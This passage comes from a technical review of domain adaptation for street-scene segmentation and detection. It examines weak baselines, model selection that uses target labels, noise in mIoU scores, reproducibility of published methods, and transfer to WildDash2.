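### Weak baselines in object detection

Object detection has had the same problem. Detectors draw boxes around objects instead of labelling every pixel, but researchers adapt them with much the same methods, namely adversarial alignment, image translation, and teacher-student self-training. Some papers reported that adaptation doubled the source-only score or beat the oracle. *Align and Distill* (Kay, Haucke and colleagues, 2024) reran five leading methods in one code base and found that much of this success came from poor reference models.

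Their rule is that the source-only model and the oracle should use every technique that works without target images. Adaptation methods commonly used two such techniques that the baselines lacked. One is strong augmentation, which randomly changes the colours of the training images and erases random parts of them. The other is keeping a running average of the network's weights, as is done for a teacher network.

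They tested this on a benchmark that adapts from Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes, which contains the same photographs with artificial fog. The score is AP50, the average precision when a box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. The two techniques raised the source-only score by 7.2 points, from 51.9 to 59.1, without training the model on any foggy images. They raised the oracle score by only 2.6 points, so the gap between the two scores, which adaptation is meant to close, shrank by 4.6 points.

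A basic teacher-student method scored 63.5 on this benchmark. It appears to gain 11.6 points over the weak baseline but gains only 4.4 over the fair one, so more than 60% of the apparent benefit did not come from the foggy images.

Adaptation did worse on Sim10k to Cityscapes, where detectors learn to find cars in video-game images. None of the five earlier methods beat the fair source-only model. One of the five was the detection version of MIC, the method that set the record on the segmentation benchmarks in 2022. Only the team's own method, ALDI++, beat the source-only model. Its reported lead of 5.7 points is over the best earlier method, not over the source-only model.

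That gain almost disappeared with a stronger network. With a transformer-based detector, the source-only model scored 81.7 and ALDI++ scored 81.8. The table also has an unlabeled score of 89.8, in the position where the corresponding table for another benchmark lists the oracle. If 89.8 is the oracle score, adaptation gained 0.1 of a possible 8.1 points.

On Foggy Cityscapes, ALDI++ and MIC still improved on the transformer-based source-only detector, so adaptation can still help when the encoder is strong. But the source-only detector beat every adapted detector that used ResNet-50. Similarly, in segmentation, the DINOv2 network without adaptation beats every adapted ResNet-101 network mentioned so far.

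Under the rule of Kay and colleagues, a fair source-only model should include DAFormer's rare class sampling and feature-distance loss, because both use only source images. With them, SegFormer scores 50.7 before self-training, which then adds 15.5 points. A comparison with the plain baseline of 45.6 would have overstated that gain by a third.

Englert and colleagues use the same architecture for all their models, which removes the largest source of unfairness. It is less clear whether their source-only model also had rare class sampling, the feature-distance loss and averaged weights. If not, some of the 8.0 points may come from those techniques rather than the Cityscapes photographs.

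### The same network with better synthetic images

Most adaptation papers use one synthetic dataset at a time, but a company building self-driving cars can use as many as it likes. Englert and colleagues therefore asked whether adaptation still helps when the source images are more varied. They trained the large DINOv2 encoder on each of three sets of synthetic images: GTA alone, GTA with SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn, and GTA with SYNTHIA and Synscapes.

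For each set, they compared a source-only model with one adapted by VFM-UDA++, the self-training method described earlier. For two of the sets, they also tried naive self-training, in which the source-only model labels all the Cityscapes photographs once. A new network then trains on the labeled photographs and the synthetic images, without any correction to the pseudo-labels.

The oracle, trained on the Cityscapes labels, scored 85.0. The last column gives the share of the gap that full adaptation closed.

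| Synthetic images | Source-only | Naive self-training | Adapted | Gain from adaptation | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 71.8 | 73.6 | 79.8 | 8.0 | 61% |
| GTA, SYNTHIA, Synscapes | 75.9 | – | 80.8 | 4.9 | 54% |
| GTA, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 80.7 | 81.5 | 1.8 | 34% |

(The paper prints a gain of 2.2 for naive self-training from GTA, but the scores give 1.8.)

Adding 2,975 unlabelled Cityscapes photographs to a GTA baseline raises the score by 8.0 points. Adding SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn instead, about 17,000 labelled synthetic images, raises it by 7.9 points without any photographs of the target. Doing both raises it by 9.7 points, far less than the sum of the two gains. The extra synthetic images and the photographs seem to fix mostly the same errors.

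Better synthetic data also helps networks with older encoders. Wei and colleagues list scores of 70.5 for a SegFormer and 67.9 for a DeepLabV3+, both trained on GTA, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn. Hoyer and colleagues got 45.6 and 31.0 from the same two designs trained on GTA alone. The training recipes differ, so not all of the improvement comes from the data. Still, the SegFormer trained on all three datasets scores higher without adaptation than DAFormer did after adapting from GTA.

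Englert and colleagues say the gain is smaller because a score is harder to improve when it is already close to the upper bound. This can only be part of the explanation, because adaptation also closed a smaller share of the gap. If it had again closed 61% of the gap, it would have added 3.2 points to the 79.7, not 1.8. The errors left after training on the better synthetic images must be harder to fix with unlabelled photographs. Some may come from labelling conventions.

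Perhaps the most useful experiment in the paper replaces UrbanSyn with Synscapes. The source-only model lost 3.8 points, but the adapted model lost only 0.7. Synscapes is a reasonable choice of training data, since Wrenninge and Unger designed it to resemble Cityscapes. Someone without labelled target photographs would have had no direct way to tell that UrbanSyn was better.

### More photographs, or a few labels?

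Unlabelled photographs are cheap, so it matters whether adaptation keeps improving with more of them. Englert and colleagues tried adding more Cityscapes photographs, and also tried a mixture of five real collections that included Cityscapes and photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

| Synthetic images | Cityscapes | More Cityscapes photographs | Five collections |
|---|---|---|---|
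| GTA | 79.8 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| GTA, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| GTA, SYNTHIA, Synscapes | 80.8 | – | 82.2 |

They conclude that more target photographs make no meaningful difference, and the first two rows support this. They don't report the spread over repeated runs, so changes of a few tenths of a point could be chance. The third row, with a gain of 1.4 points, is a possible exception. Its score is also the highest in the study for a model trained with only synthetic labels.

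In Englert and Dubbelman's other experiments, however, changing the target from Cityscapes to the five collections lowered the Cityscapes score of the model they do not name. The score fell by 3.7 points when GTA was the only source and by 0.7 points with three synthetic sources. A more varied target may make the training less specific to Cityscapes, and this effect seems smaller with a stronger network and more varied source images.

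Labels had a clearer effect. The team added a second stage of training that used 186 labelled Cityscapes photographs, a sixteenth of the training set. All the models in this table were first trained on GTA, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn.

| Cityscapes data | mIoU |
|---|---|
| None | 79.7 |
| 2,975 photographs without labels | 81.5 |
| 186 photographs with labels | 83.0 |
| 186 with labels, the rest without | 85.1 |
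| 2,975 photographs with labels | 85.1 |

The 186 labelled photographs added 3.3 points on their own, compared with 1.8 for 2,975 unlabelled ones. Together they added 5.4, slightly more than the sum. Labels and unlabelled photographs therefore seem to help with different errors, unlike unlabelled photographs and extra synthetic images. This may be because a few labels are enough to teach the network the Cityscapes conventions, which it can then apply when it labels the other photographs.

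The result matches full supervision with a sixteenth of the labels. At an hour and a half per photograph, labelling takes about 280 hours instead of almost 4,500. The three synthetic datasets added only 1.6 points, since the same network scored 83.5 without them, using the 186 labels and the unlabelled photographs. With all 2,975 labels, the synthetic datasets added 0.1 points.

### Had the source-only model really never met Cityscapes?

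Englert and colleagues call a model source-only if its fine-tuning uses no target data, a definition that doesn't cover the encoder's pretraining. DINOv2's makers pretrained it on LVD-142M, a collection of about 142 million images. To build the collection, they started with established datasets and searched a huge pool of web images for similar pictures. Those datasets probably included the Cityscapes training photographs.

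If so, the encoder learned partly from web images that its makers had selected for their resemblance to Cityscapes. It would still not have been trained on any Cityscapes labels, and the 500 validation photographs would not have guided the search. But the model that scored 71.8 would, in a loose sense, have been partly adapted to Cityscapes before it was trained on GTA.

This matters most for the size of the gain. The source-only model, the adapted model and the oracle all use the same encoder, so comparing them is fair. But if pretraining already supplied some of the improvement that adaptation would otherwise add, adaptation might add more than 8.0 points for a target that had no influence on the choice of pretraining images, such as the inside of a factory.

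Results with frozen encoders give a rough idea of whether DINOv2 has a special advantage on Cityscapes. With GTA as the only source, DINOv2-L scores 5.9 points higher than EVA02-L on Cityscapes. Its lead is 8.7 points on BDD and 5.6 on Mapillary Vistas, two other collections of street photographs. If DINOv2's advantage were specific to Cityscapes, its lead should be largest there, but it is larger on BDD. However, a search based on Cityscapes might well have brought in street scenes of all kinds, which would help on all three datasets.

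Other encoders can also reach high source-only scores. InternVL reaches 71.0 with Rein-G, but it is far larger, at 6 billion parameters, and its pretraining data may also overlap with street datasets. Determining how much the Cityscapes-based search matters would require a version of DINOv2 trained without it.

Cheon and colleagues used the newer DINOv3 only to help train a network with the older MiT-B5 encoder, and they compared their score of 77.4 only with other adapted models. Their results therefore do not show how well a DINOv3 encoder would do after training on GTA alone, or how much adaptation would add.

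### A small addition or a safeguard?

Englert and colleagues doubt that adaptation will be a key technology for self-driving cars. With good synthetic data, it adds about 2 points and complicates training. Labelling a few hundred photographs helps more, and a carmaker can afford to do that. The team also found that adaptation gave no gain on Cityscapes when the labelled training data was varied photographs from other places, which further weakens the case for a carmaker that already has such photographs.

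The results can also be read more favourably, as evidence that adaptation protects against a poor choice of source data. Source-only scores range from 71.8 to 79.7 across the three synthetic sets, but scores after adaptation to Cityscapes range only from 79.8 to 81.5. The worst source set with adaptation did as well as the best one without it. Adaptation never lowered the Cityscapes score in the synthetic experiments, and it also raised the score on WildDash2, which none of the models had trained on.

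I find the second reading more convincing for anyone who has no target labels. The 1.8-point gain applies only to those who chose UrbanSyn, and they could not have known in advance that it was the right choice. The evidence for a safeguard is still thin, because it comes from three overlapping source sets, one target and one network. In detection, five published methods did worse than a well-trained baseline, which is another reason for caution.

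Someone with no target labels also couldn't check whether the safeguard had worked. With a few hundred labelled photographs they could, but they could then also compare source sets directly and would have less need for the safeguard.

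## How reliable are the published scores as measurements?

Checks of published adaptation code show that most benchmark researchers use the Cityscapes labels to pick the best-scoring version of their method, or do something similar. Their scores therefore come from methods tuned with target labels, which a real user would not have. Many published margins are also so small that luck could explain them.

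### The settings have to come from somewhere

An adaptation method has hyperparameters, settings that researchers must fix before training, such as the weight of an adversarial loss or the confidence threshold for pseudo-labels. It also needs a stopping point, because a model can get worse with further training. In supervised learning, researchers make these choices by comparing candidate models on held-back labelled images. UDA has no labelled target images to hold back. Held-back source images are a poor substitute, since a model that hardly adapts may label them best.

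On GTA to Cityscapes, the choice of model can change the score by more than 8 points. *Mixed Samples as Probes for Unsupervised Model Selection in Domain Adaptation* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared 66 candidate models that differed in the weight of the adversarial loss and the length of training. Scores ranged from 33.8 to 42.2 for AdaptSeg, the output-alignment method of Tsai and colleagues, and from 33.1 to 41.8 for ADVENT. Tsai and colleagues' source-only model scored 36.6, so an unlucky choice can be worse than no adaptation.

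Most researchers use target labels to choose the model. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, looked at 49 adaptation papers from leading conferences, 35 of which had official code. In 33 of those 35, the code used target labels for this choice. Six papers claimed to use an established label-free rule, but the code for five of them used target labels.

Using target labels to tune methods or select results is a long-standing practice. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) already lists groups that tuned on some or all of the target labels, and notes that their results can be read as an upper bound on what a method could do. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (October 2025) reported that the score for every rival method in its comparison was that method's best target accuracy, as measured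 with the labels.

Those checks mostly concern image classification, which gives each picture a single label. For segmentation, Araslanov and Roth (2021) describe the usual procedure in *Self-supervised Augmentation Consistency for Adapting Semantic Segmentation*. Researchers use the labels of 500 random photographs from the Cityscapes training set to choose a model, then report its score on the 500 validation photographs. The validation labels are also public, so researchers could choose the model using the same photographs that they use for the final score. Readers often can't tell which photographs were used to choose the model. In *Tune it the Right Way*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021) list eight papers that do not clearly describe how they chose their settings, including the AdaptSeg and ADVENT papers.

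Both procedures use target labels to choose settings, so neither is truly unsupervised. Choosing on the validation photographs also inflates the score, since the winner is partly the model that happens to suit those 500 photographs. If ten models are equally good and their measured scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 0.8 points too high on average. The inflation would be smaller for models saved during a single training run, because their errors are similar. Testing the winner on fresh photographs removes this inflation.

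### Choosing a model without labels

Researchers have proposed many rules, called validators, for ranking models without target labels. The simplest, entropy, ranks models higher when their predictions on the target data are more certain, so it fails when a model is confidently wrong.

Saito and colleagues proposed soft neighbourhood density (SND), which measures whether the model gives near-identical predictions to groups of target samples. For segmentation, they draw 100 random pixels from each photograph and compute

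P_ij = exp(f_i · f_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(f_i · f_k / τ)

SND = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_j P_ij log P_ij

Here f_i is the list of class probabilities at pixel i, scaled to length 1. N is the number of pixels, and τ is 0.05. The sums leave out each pixel's comparison with itself. P_ij is large if pixels i and j have similar predictions, and the entropy of P_ij is high if pixel i has many equally close neighbours. The rule is to average this entropy over the photographs and pick the model with the highest average.

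The test used GTA to Cityscapes, and the candidates for each method were models trained with five different loss weights and saved at different points in training. The first column of scores gives the worst candidate's score, and each other column gives the score of the candidate picked by one selection rule. Each score is an average over three runs, shown with the spread between runs.

| Method | Worst candidate | Held-back GTA frames | Entropy | SND | Target labels |
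|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptSeg | 31.1 ± 0.5 | 35.6 ± 2.9 | 39.3 ± 1.1 | 39.5 ± 0.8 | 40.4 ± 0.5 |
| ADVENT | 21.0 ± 2.5 | 37.2 ± 1.6 | 35.6 ± 3.7 | 40.2 ± 0.5 | 43.6 ± 0.3 |

ADVENT leads AdaptSeg by 3.2 points when models are selected using target labels and by 0.7 points when they are selected using SND. When they are selected using entropy, AdaptSeg leads by 3.7 points. The comparison may therefore be unfair even if every method uses the labels, because they help some methods more than others.

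Saito and colleagues conclude that ADVENT is more sensitive to its settings than AdaptSeg. Part of that difference may come from the range of loss weights they tested. The largest weight was 500 times the smallest for ADVENT, but only ten times for AdaptSeg. A narrower range would probably have made ADVENT look easier to tune.

Hu and colleagues designed a different rule, MixVal, which blends two target images and checks whether the model's prediction for the blend matches the same blend of its predictions for the originals. On GTA to Cityscapes, MixVal selected the best AdaptSeg model, which scored 42.2, and an ADVENT model that scored 40.0, compared with 41.8 for the best ADVENT model. Even when target labels were used to choose the models, AdaptSeg beat ADVENT, the reverse of the order in the table above. The two teams used different code.

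### Larger losses in classification

The biggest studies of validators all use classification. Musgrave and colleagues implemented algorithms from 20 papers and tested them on 19 pairs of domains, such as photographs and drawings of household objects, with 100 random settings for each algorithm on each pair. On 11 of the pairs, they then tested rules for selecting both the algorithm and its settings without labels. The best rule gives high scores to models that are certain about each image but use all the classes. Even after they discarded models that did badly on the source, the models selected by this rule averaged 68.7% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for models selected with labels. On most pairs, this loss was larger than the difference between the best algorithm and DANN, an adversarial method from 2016.

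In this study, SND picked models that did no better than guessing, with 3.2% accuracy on a task with 31 classes. Saito and colleagues had warned that SND can wrongly favor a model that gives every target sample the same prediction. Their short lists of sensible settings probably produced few such models, whereas a random search over 100 settings produces more.

*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) compared 15 validators, which are criteria for selecting models, on 21 pairs of domains, using six algorithms with ten settings each. Models selected using target labels averaged 69.9%. The most consistent validator, a measure of cluster quality called V-measure, reached 66.3%. The source-only model scored 63.5%, so selecting without target labels lost more than half of the average gain from adaptation. For each algorithm, fewer than half of the saved models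 beat the source-only model.

Ericsson and colleagues also found that the best validators worked better on target images the model had not adapted to. Musgrave and colleagues had reused the adaptation images because they considered overfitting unlikely without labels. Some of the loss they measured may come from this reuse.

The latest attempt is *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026), in which each of several validators selects a model from every algorithm. The method averages the selected models' predictions and deploys the single model that agrees most with this average. It scored 84.5% over seven transfers between collections of brain scans or chest X-rays, compared with 81.5% for the best single validator.

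The table shows the best label-free result from each study. The first three rows are classification accuracies and the others are mIoU on Cityscapes, so the losses are only roughly comparable.

| Study | With target labels | Best label-free rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musgrave and colleagues | 82.6 | 68.7 | 13.9 |
| Ericsson and colleagues | 69.9 | 66.3 | 3.6 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 90.8 | 84.5 | 6.3 |
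| Saito and colleagues, AdaptSeg | 40.4 | 39.5 | 0.9 |
| Saito and colleagues, ADVENT | 43.6 | 40.2 | 3.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, AdaptSeg | 42.2 | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, ADVENT | 41.8 | 40.0 | 1.8 |

Segmentation looks better here, but the evidence is thin. Both segmentation studies cover the same two adversarial methods from 2018 and 2019, and neither covers the self-training methods that now lead the benchmark. They also test the choice of settings within one method at a time, which is easier than choosing between methods. *SALUDA* (2023) reports a related result for labelling points in laser scans of streets. Three validators all selected usable models, though the one that relied on source data did worse than the other two.

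Even these losses may be underestimates, because each row gives the rule that did best, and identifying that rule required target labels. The agreement rule of Xiong and colleagues could also fail on street scenes if, for example, every candidate has learned from GTA to label trams as buses, since they would all agree on the wrong answer.

### Is using the labels so bad?

One defence of selection with target labels is that it measures a method's potential, which researchers may reasonably want to know. Papers would only need to say that this is what they measure, and not present the result as the performance a user would get.

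Another argument for choosing a model with target labels is that a real user could label a few photographs for this purpose. Musgrave and colleagues reply that anyone with target labels should train on them. The Cityscapes results support their view. *Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) reports a score of 65.9 from training on GTA frames plus 500 labelled photographs. In the same year, Araslanov and Roth used the labels of 500 photographs only to choose their model, which scored 53.8. The two systems differ in other ways, but the 12-point gap is large.

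Label-free selection may also improve on current practice. *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that an automatic search guided by label-free measures found better settings than manual tuning for four popular methods.

### How much of a point is noise?

The mIoU weights 19 classes equally, so a 19-point change in a single rare class moves it by one point. A lead of 0.3 points, such as 75.9 over 75.6, could come from a 5.7-point difference in one class.

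The train class alone decides the ranking of two methods in Araslanov and Roth's comparison. PIT has a mean IoU of 50.6 and SA-I2I has 50.4, but PIT's IoU for trains is 25.7 and SA-I2I's is 0.0. Without that class, SA-I2I would lead by 53.2 to 52.0.

Train scores are also very unstable within a single method. Araslanov and Roth tested eight versions of their method, switching three components for rare classes on and off. The IoU for trains ranged from 0.0 to 29.2, a difference worth 1.5 points of mIoU. The best version overall scored 17.3 on trains. They advise against drawing strong conclusions from the score of any single class, since a pixel that a model stops labeling "train" must get another label.

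The scores are also less precise because the test photographs contain few examples of some objects. Suppose the 500 validation photographs showed 20 trains, all the same size, and a model labelled them perfectly with no false alarms. Missing one train would lower the IoU for trains by 5 points and the mIoU by 0.26, so a lead of 0.3 points could depend on about one train.

Scores also depend on the random seed, the number that determines the order of the images and other random choices in training. In Hoyer and colleagues' runs, it affected the final score for bicycles. Saito and colleagues' best models varied by 0.5 points for AdaptSeg and 0.3 for ADVENT over three runs. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and newer methods may have a larger or smaller spread.

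If a method's score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. With σ = 0.5, this is 0.7 points, so two equally good methods would differ by at least 0.3 points in about two-thirds of comparisons. A gap of 0.3 between two methods' averages would need about 22 runs of each to pass the usual 5% significance test. For a gap of one point, two runs of each would be enough if σ were known exactly. By this standard, the 1.8-point gain from adaptation over Englert and colleagues' strongest synthetic baseline is probably real.

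Repeating the training doesn't show how much a score depends on the choice of test photographs. Araslanov and Roth submitted six adapted models to the Cityscapes test server, which scores them on 1,525 photographs whose labels are withheld. The test scores ranged from 1.0 points below the models' validation scores to 1.9 points above them. Araslanov and Roth had not tuned on the validation photographs, so these differences give an idea of how much a score can change with the photographs alone. A change of photographs shifts the scores of different methods partly together, so it affects rankings less than the scores themselves.

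### Different set-ups in the same table

Comparison tables often mix results from different networks and procedures. Some papers average a model's predictions over several resized copies of each test photograph, which usually raises the score. Araslanov and Roth restricted their tables to results without such averaging. Image and crop size matter even more, as HRDA's gain over DAFormer showed.

The choice of segmentation network can affect the score even when researchers treat it as a detail. Many papers with a VGG-16 encoder used FCN-8s and others used DeepLabV2, and their results often appeared side by side. When Araslanov and Roth replaced DeepLabV2 with FCN-8s in their own method, the score from GTA stayed at 49.9 but the score from SYNTHIA fell from 49.1 to 46.8, so a correction based on one benchmark would have been wrong for the other.

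Authors also tend to copy older methods' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. Musgrave and colleagues found that baselines were rarely rerun in classification papers, so a baseline may have actually been run only a few times over the years.

### What happens when someone else runs the code

Piva, de Geus and Dubbelman, in *Empirical Generalization Study*, wanted to compare leading methods for adaptation and domain generalisation, and first checked whether they could reproduce them. They considered nine. Three had no public code, and one needed an extra network that its authors had not released. They ran the other five:

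| Method | Reported mIoU | Obtained | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProDA | 57.5 | 56.2 | −2.3% |
| DSP | 55.0 | 52.0 | −5.5% |
| SAC | 53.8 | 52.9 | −1.7% |
| WildNet | 50.1 | 49.0 | −2.2% |
| RobustNet | 51.5 | 51.1 | −0.8% |

(SAC is the method of Araslanov and Roth. The last two rows are domain generalisation methods.)

Piva and colleagues excluded DSP because its score fell by more than 5%. This limit is relative, so a method with a reported score of 55.0 could lose 2.7 points and still pass, though many neighbouring methods are separated by far less. DSP is 1.2 points ahead of SAC in the published scores but 0.9 points behind it in the reruns.

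All five reruns scored below the published figure. If published scores came from typical runs, some reruns should score above them. Authors may report their best run, or the people repeating the work may miss a detail that mattered. Cheon and colleagues' reruns on the DAFormer network also fell short of the published scores, by 1.6 points for DAFormer, 0.1 for HRDA and 0.7 for MIC. But the same team got 57.6 from DAFormer's training method on DeepLabV2, higher than the 56.0 Hoyer and colleagues had reported.

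### Better reporting, and what it costs

Each of these faults can be fixed, and some of the fixes require little computing time. The computing times below assume 16 hours per run, which is how long DAFormer takes on one consumer graphics card.

| Fault | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Target labels choose the settings | Fix a label-free rule in advance, list the candidates, and report its choice next to the best candidate | Little extra computing if the candidates already exist, but a lower headline score |
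| Validation photographs choose the model and score it | Choose on the validation set and report on the test server | A limited number of submissions, and few older results to compare with |
| Chance differences between runs | Report the average and spread of at least three runs | 48 hours per method instead of 16, or about 350 hours to resolve a gap of 0.3 |
| Rare classes decide the ranking | Publish all class scores, and recompute the mIoU on many random resamplings of the test photographs | No further training |
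| Different set-ups and copied rows | Rerun the main rivals with the same network, image size and test procedure | 240 hours for five rivals with three runs each |
| Results that nobody can repeat | Release the code, including the part that chooses the model, and the trained weights | Time to prepare and maintain them |

The test server remedy, proposed by Araslanov and Roth, fixes only the double use of the validation photographs. Researchers would still be using target labels to choose the model, so a method also needs the label-free rule to be called unsupervised. Saito and colleagues recommend publishing the selection code. They accept a small set of target labels for methods that no label-free rule can tune, provided the paper discusses it openly. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) shows how to keep that set small by collecting labels specifically to distinguish between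 the candidate models.

Label-free selection takes much more computing when the algorithm must be chosen too. Xiong and colleagues chose between nine algorithms with three settings each, and a run on brain scans took 6 to 15 hours. At that rate, the 27 runs for one new target would take roughly 160 to 400 hours, not counting the five-fold repetition they used to measure the spread. A company with a single target may well do better to have people label 100 street photographs, which would take 150 hours.

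## Does a model adapted to one set of streets work better on streets it never saw?

Adapting a model to one set of streets can also improve it on streets it never saw, but the gain on Cityscapes is a poor predictor of the gain elsewhere. In 2025 experiments, Englert and colleagues adapted a GTA-trained network to Cityscapes, and its score rose by 8.0 points there and by 3.5 points on WildDash2, a collection of photographs not used in training. When they started from a better set of synthetic images, adaptation added only 1.8 points on Cityscapes but still 3.4 on WildDash2.

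### A narrow target

One project took all the Cityscapes photographs with one camera system, in and around Germany and mostly in fair weather. Piva and colleagues compared the pixel brightness of these photographs with that of Mapillary Vistas, a set of street photographs from around the world. The Cityscapes values cluster around a clear peak, which suggests that many of the pictures have a similar style, while the Mapillary values are spread much more evenly.

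They also measured how well a network trained on one street dataset does on the others. The network was always DeepLabV2, trained with human labels. BDD comes from the United States, IDD from cities in India and KITTI from around Karlsruhe. WildDash contains difficult scenes from many countries, some with rain, darkness or overexposure.

| Trained on | Cityscapes | BDD | Mapillary | WildDash | IDD | KITTI |
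|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 69.8 | 43.2 | 39.8 | 32.9 | 43.5 | 49.6 |
| BDD | 51.1 | 54.4 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 51.8 | 47.2 |
| Mapillary | 60.1 | 54.6 | 55.0 | 48.2 | 55.0 | 52.8 |
| WildDash | 56.4 | 51.4 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 56.0 | 46.9 |

The Cityscapes network was trained on real photographs, so it faced no synthetic-to-real gap, but it still lost more than half of its score on WildDash. An adapted model that matched the Cityscapes oracle could lose just as much on unfamiliar streets. Training on Mapillary instead lowers the Cityscapes score by 9.7 points but raises the WildDash score by 15.3. Some of that gain may come from the larger training set, since Mapillary has 18,000 training photographs and Cityscapes has 2,975.

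Newer encoders lose much less accuracy on unfamiliar streets. Wei and colleagues trained Radio-Giant, the largest encoder of its family in their tests, on labelled Cityscapes photographs, and it scored 66.0 on BDD and 76.9 on Mapillary. Much of the weakness in the table therefore comes from the old network rather than from Cityscapes.

### Gains on Cityscapes and gains on WildDash2

Englert and colleagues added a test on WildDash2 to their study of adaptation with foundation models. They chose Cityscapes as the target partly because it is narrow, to test whether a network that specialises in it becomes less accurate on other streets. The theory guarantees neither outcome, because the Ben-David bound covers only one target at a time.

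The table gives scores before and after adaptation to Cityscapes. In the last two rows, the labelled training images are real photographs. ACDC contains images of streets in fog, rain and snow, and at night.

| Labelled training images | Cityscapes | Gain | WildDash2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 71.8 → 79.8 | +8.0 | 65.5 → 69.0 | +3.5 |
| GTA, SYNTHIA, Synscapes | 75.9 → 80.8 | +4.9 | 67.2 → 70.0 | +2.8 |
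| GTA, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 79.7 → 81.5 | +1.8 | 67.3 → 70.7 | +3.4 |
| BDD | 77.7 → 80.3 | +2.6 | 67.9 → 70.4 | +2.5 |
| BDD, Mapillary, ACDC | 83.0 → 82.7 | −0.3 | 73.9 → 74.7 | +0.8 |

(The paper prints a WildDash2 gain of 3.8 for BDD, but the scores give 2.5.)

In the first four rows, the gain on Cityscapes ranges from 1.8 to 8.0 points, while the gain on WildDash2 stays between 2.5 and 3.5. Someone judging by Cityscapes alone would overestimate the benefit elsewhere when the source is GTA and underestimate it when the source includes UrbanSyn. In the last row, one score rises and the other falls, but changes that small could be chance.

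One explanation is that a network learns some things from the Cityscapes photographs that are useful for any photograph of a street, and others that are specific to Cityscapes. Englert and colleagues suggest the first part when they point out that WildDash2, like Cityscapes and unlike the synthetic sources, consists of real images. It also fits the results of Wei and colleagues, in which Radio-Giant scored 3.1 points higher on BDD and 5.2 higher on Mapillary after training on labelled Cityscapes photographs than after training on GTA, which has eight times as many images.

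The specific part would explain why UrbanSyn changes the results so much. Adding SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn to GTA raised the source-only score by 7.9 points on Cityscapes but only 1.8 on WildDash2. On Cityscapes, that benefit largely overlapped with the benefit of adaptation. On WildDash2, the two benefits added up, with 1.8 points from the synthetic images alone, 3.5 from adaptation alone and 5.2 from both. The small gain of 1.8 points from adaptation on Cityscapes, which makes adaptation look almost unnecessary, therefore depends on the choice of test photographs.

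The BDD row is harder to explain. That network had already learned from real photographs, yet adapting it to German streets still gained 2.5 points on WildDash2. The gain could come from more varied training images, or the mixing, masking and weight averaging in the training recipe could help on their own. A run with the whole recipe but no Cityscapes photographs would separate the two effects.

Naive self-training is a partial check because it leaves those techniques out. It raised the WildDash2 score by 1.4 points with GTA as the source and by 1.6 with the three sets with UrbanSyn, a little under half the gain from full adaptation. At least some of the gain therefore doesn't depend on those techniques.

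The adapted network scores higher than the source-only GTA network on both Cityscapes and WildDash2, although its score drops more between the two datasets (10.8 points, compared with 6.3). Judging the models by the size of that drop would be a mistake, because it would make the adapted network look more fragile even though it performs better on both datasets.

### Labels can narrow a model more than adaptation does

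On Cityscapes, fine-tuning on a few labelled photographs worked better than adaptation, but on WildDash2 adaptation did slightly better. With GTA, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn as the synthetic training data, fine-tuning on 186 labelled Cityscapes photographs scored 70.0 on WildDash2, and adaptation with 2,975 unlabelled photographs scored 70.7.

The contrast is stronger when the network starts from varied real photographs. A network trained on the labels of BDD, Mapillary and ACDC scored 73.9 on WildDash2. Further training on the 186 Cityscapes labels raised its Cityscapes score by half a point but lowered its WildDash2 score to 71.7. When Englert and colleagues used adaptation in both rounds of training, the WildDash2 score fell less, from 74.7 to 73.8.

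The likely reason is that adaptation keeps the labelled source images in the training, while the second round uses only Cityscapes. A network that is no longer trained on snow and foreign road signs may get worse at segmenting them. The advice to label a few hundred photographs instead of adapting therefore holds for a fleet that stays in one region, but a company with cars in many countries would need to check how well a network trained on those labels works elsewhere.

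Varied unlabelled photographs had the opposite effect. Replacing the Cityscapes target with the five collections mentioned earlier made no consistent difference on Cityscapes but raised the WildDash2 score in all three comparisons, by 1.5 points from GTA, 1.3 with Synscapes and 0.3 with UrbanSyn.

Englert and Dubbelman found a sharper trade-off in experiments where they do not name the network. The wider target lowered the Cityscapes score but raised the WildDash2 score, by 1.7 points with GTA as the source and by 5.3 points (from 61.8 to 67.1) with three synthetic sources. In both cases, choosing the target data by Cityscapes score would have led to a lower WildDash2 score.

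### The higher Cityscapes score is not always the more robust model

The same paper reports scores for MIC, adapted from GTA to Cityscapes, and for a DINOv2 network, which has a much stronger encoder and was trained on GTA alone. MIC scores 4.1 points higher on Cityscapes (75.9 against 71.8) but 10.3 points lower on WildDash2 (55.2 against 65.5), whose streets neither model had seen.

Much of this difference comes from the encoder, which is larger in the DINOv2 network and had far more varied pretraining, so it isn't evidence that adaptation does harm. But a benchmark that reports only Cityscapes scores would rank the two models in the wrong order for anyone who wanted to drive outside Germany. The two scores can also move in opposite directions within one method. Giving MIC extra synthetic data and a wider target lowered its Cityscapes score, as described earlier, but raised its WildDash2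 score by 4.9 points.

Englert and Dubbelman also tried ten encoder designs with one adaptation method and the same wider set of data. Encoders that scored higher on Cityscapes mostly scored higher on WildDash2 too, with some large exceptions. The encoder of SAM 2, a newer version of the Segment Anything Model, beat EVA-02 by 2.0 points on Cityscapes but scored 3.9 points lower on WildDash2. MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, beat one trained on ImageNet labels by 1.0 point on Cityscapes but scored 4.4 points lower on WildDash2.

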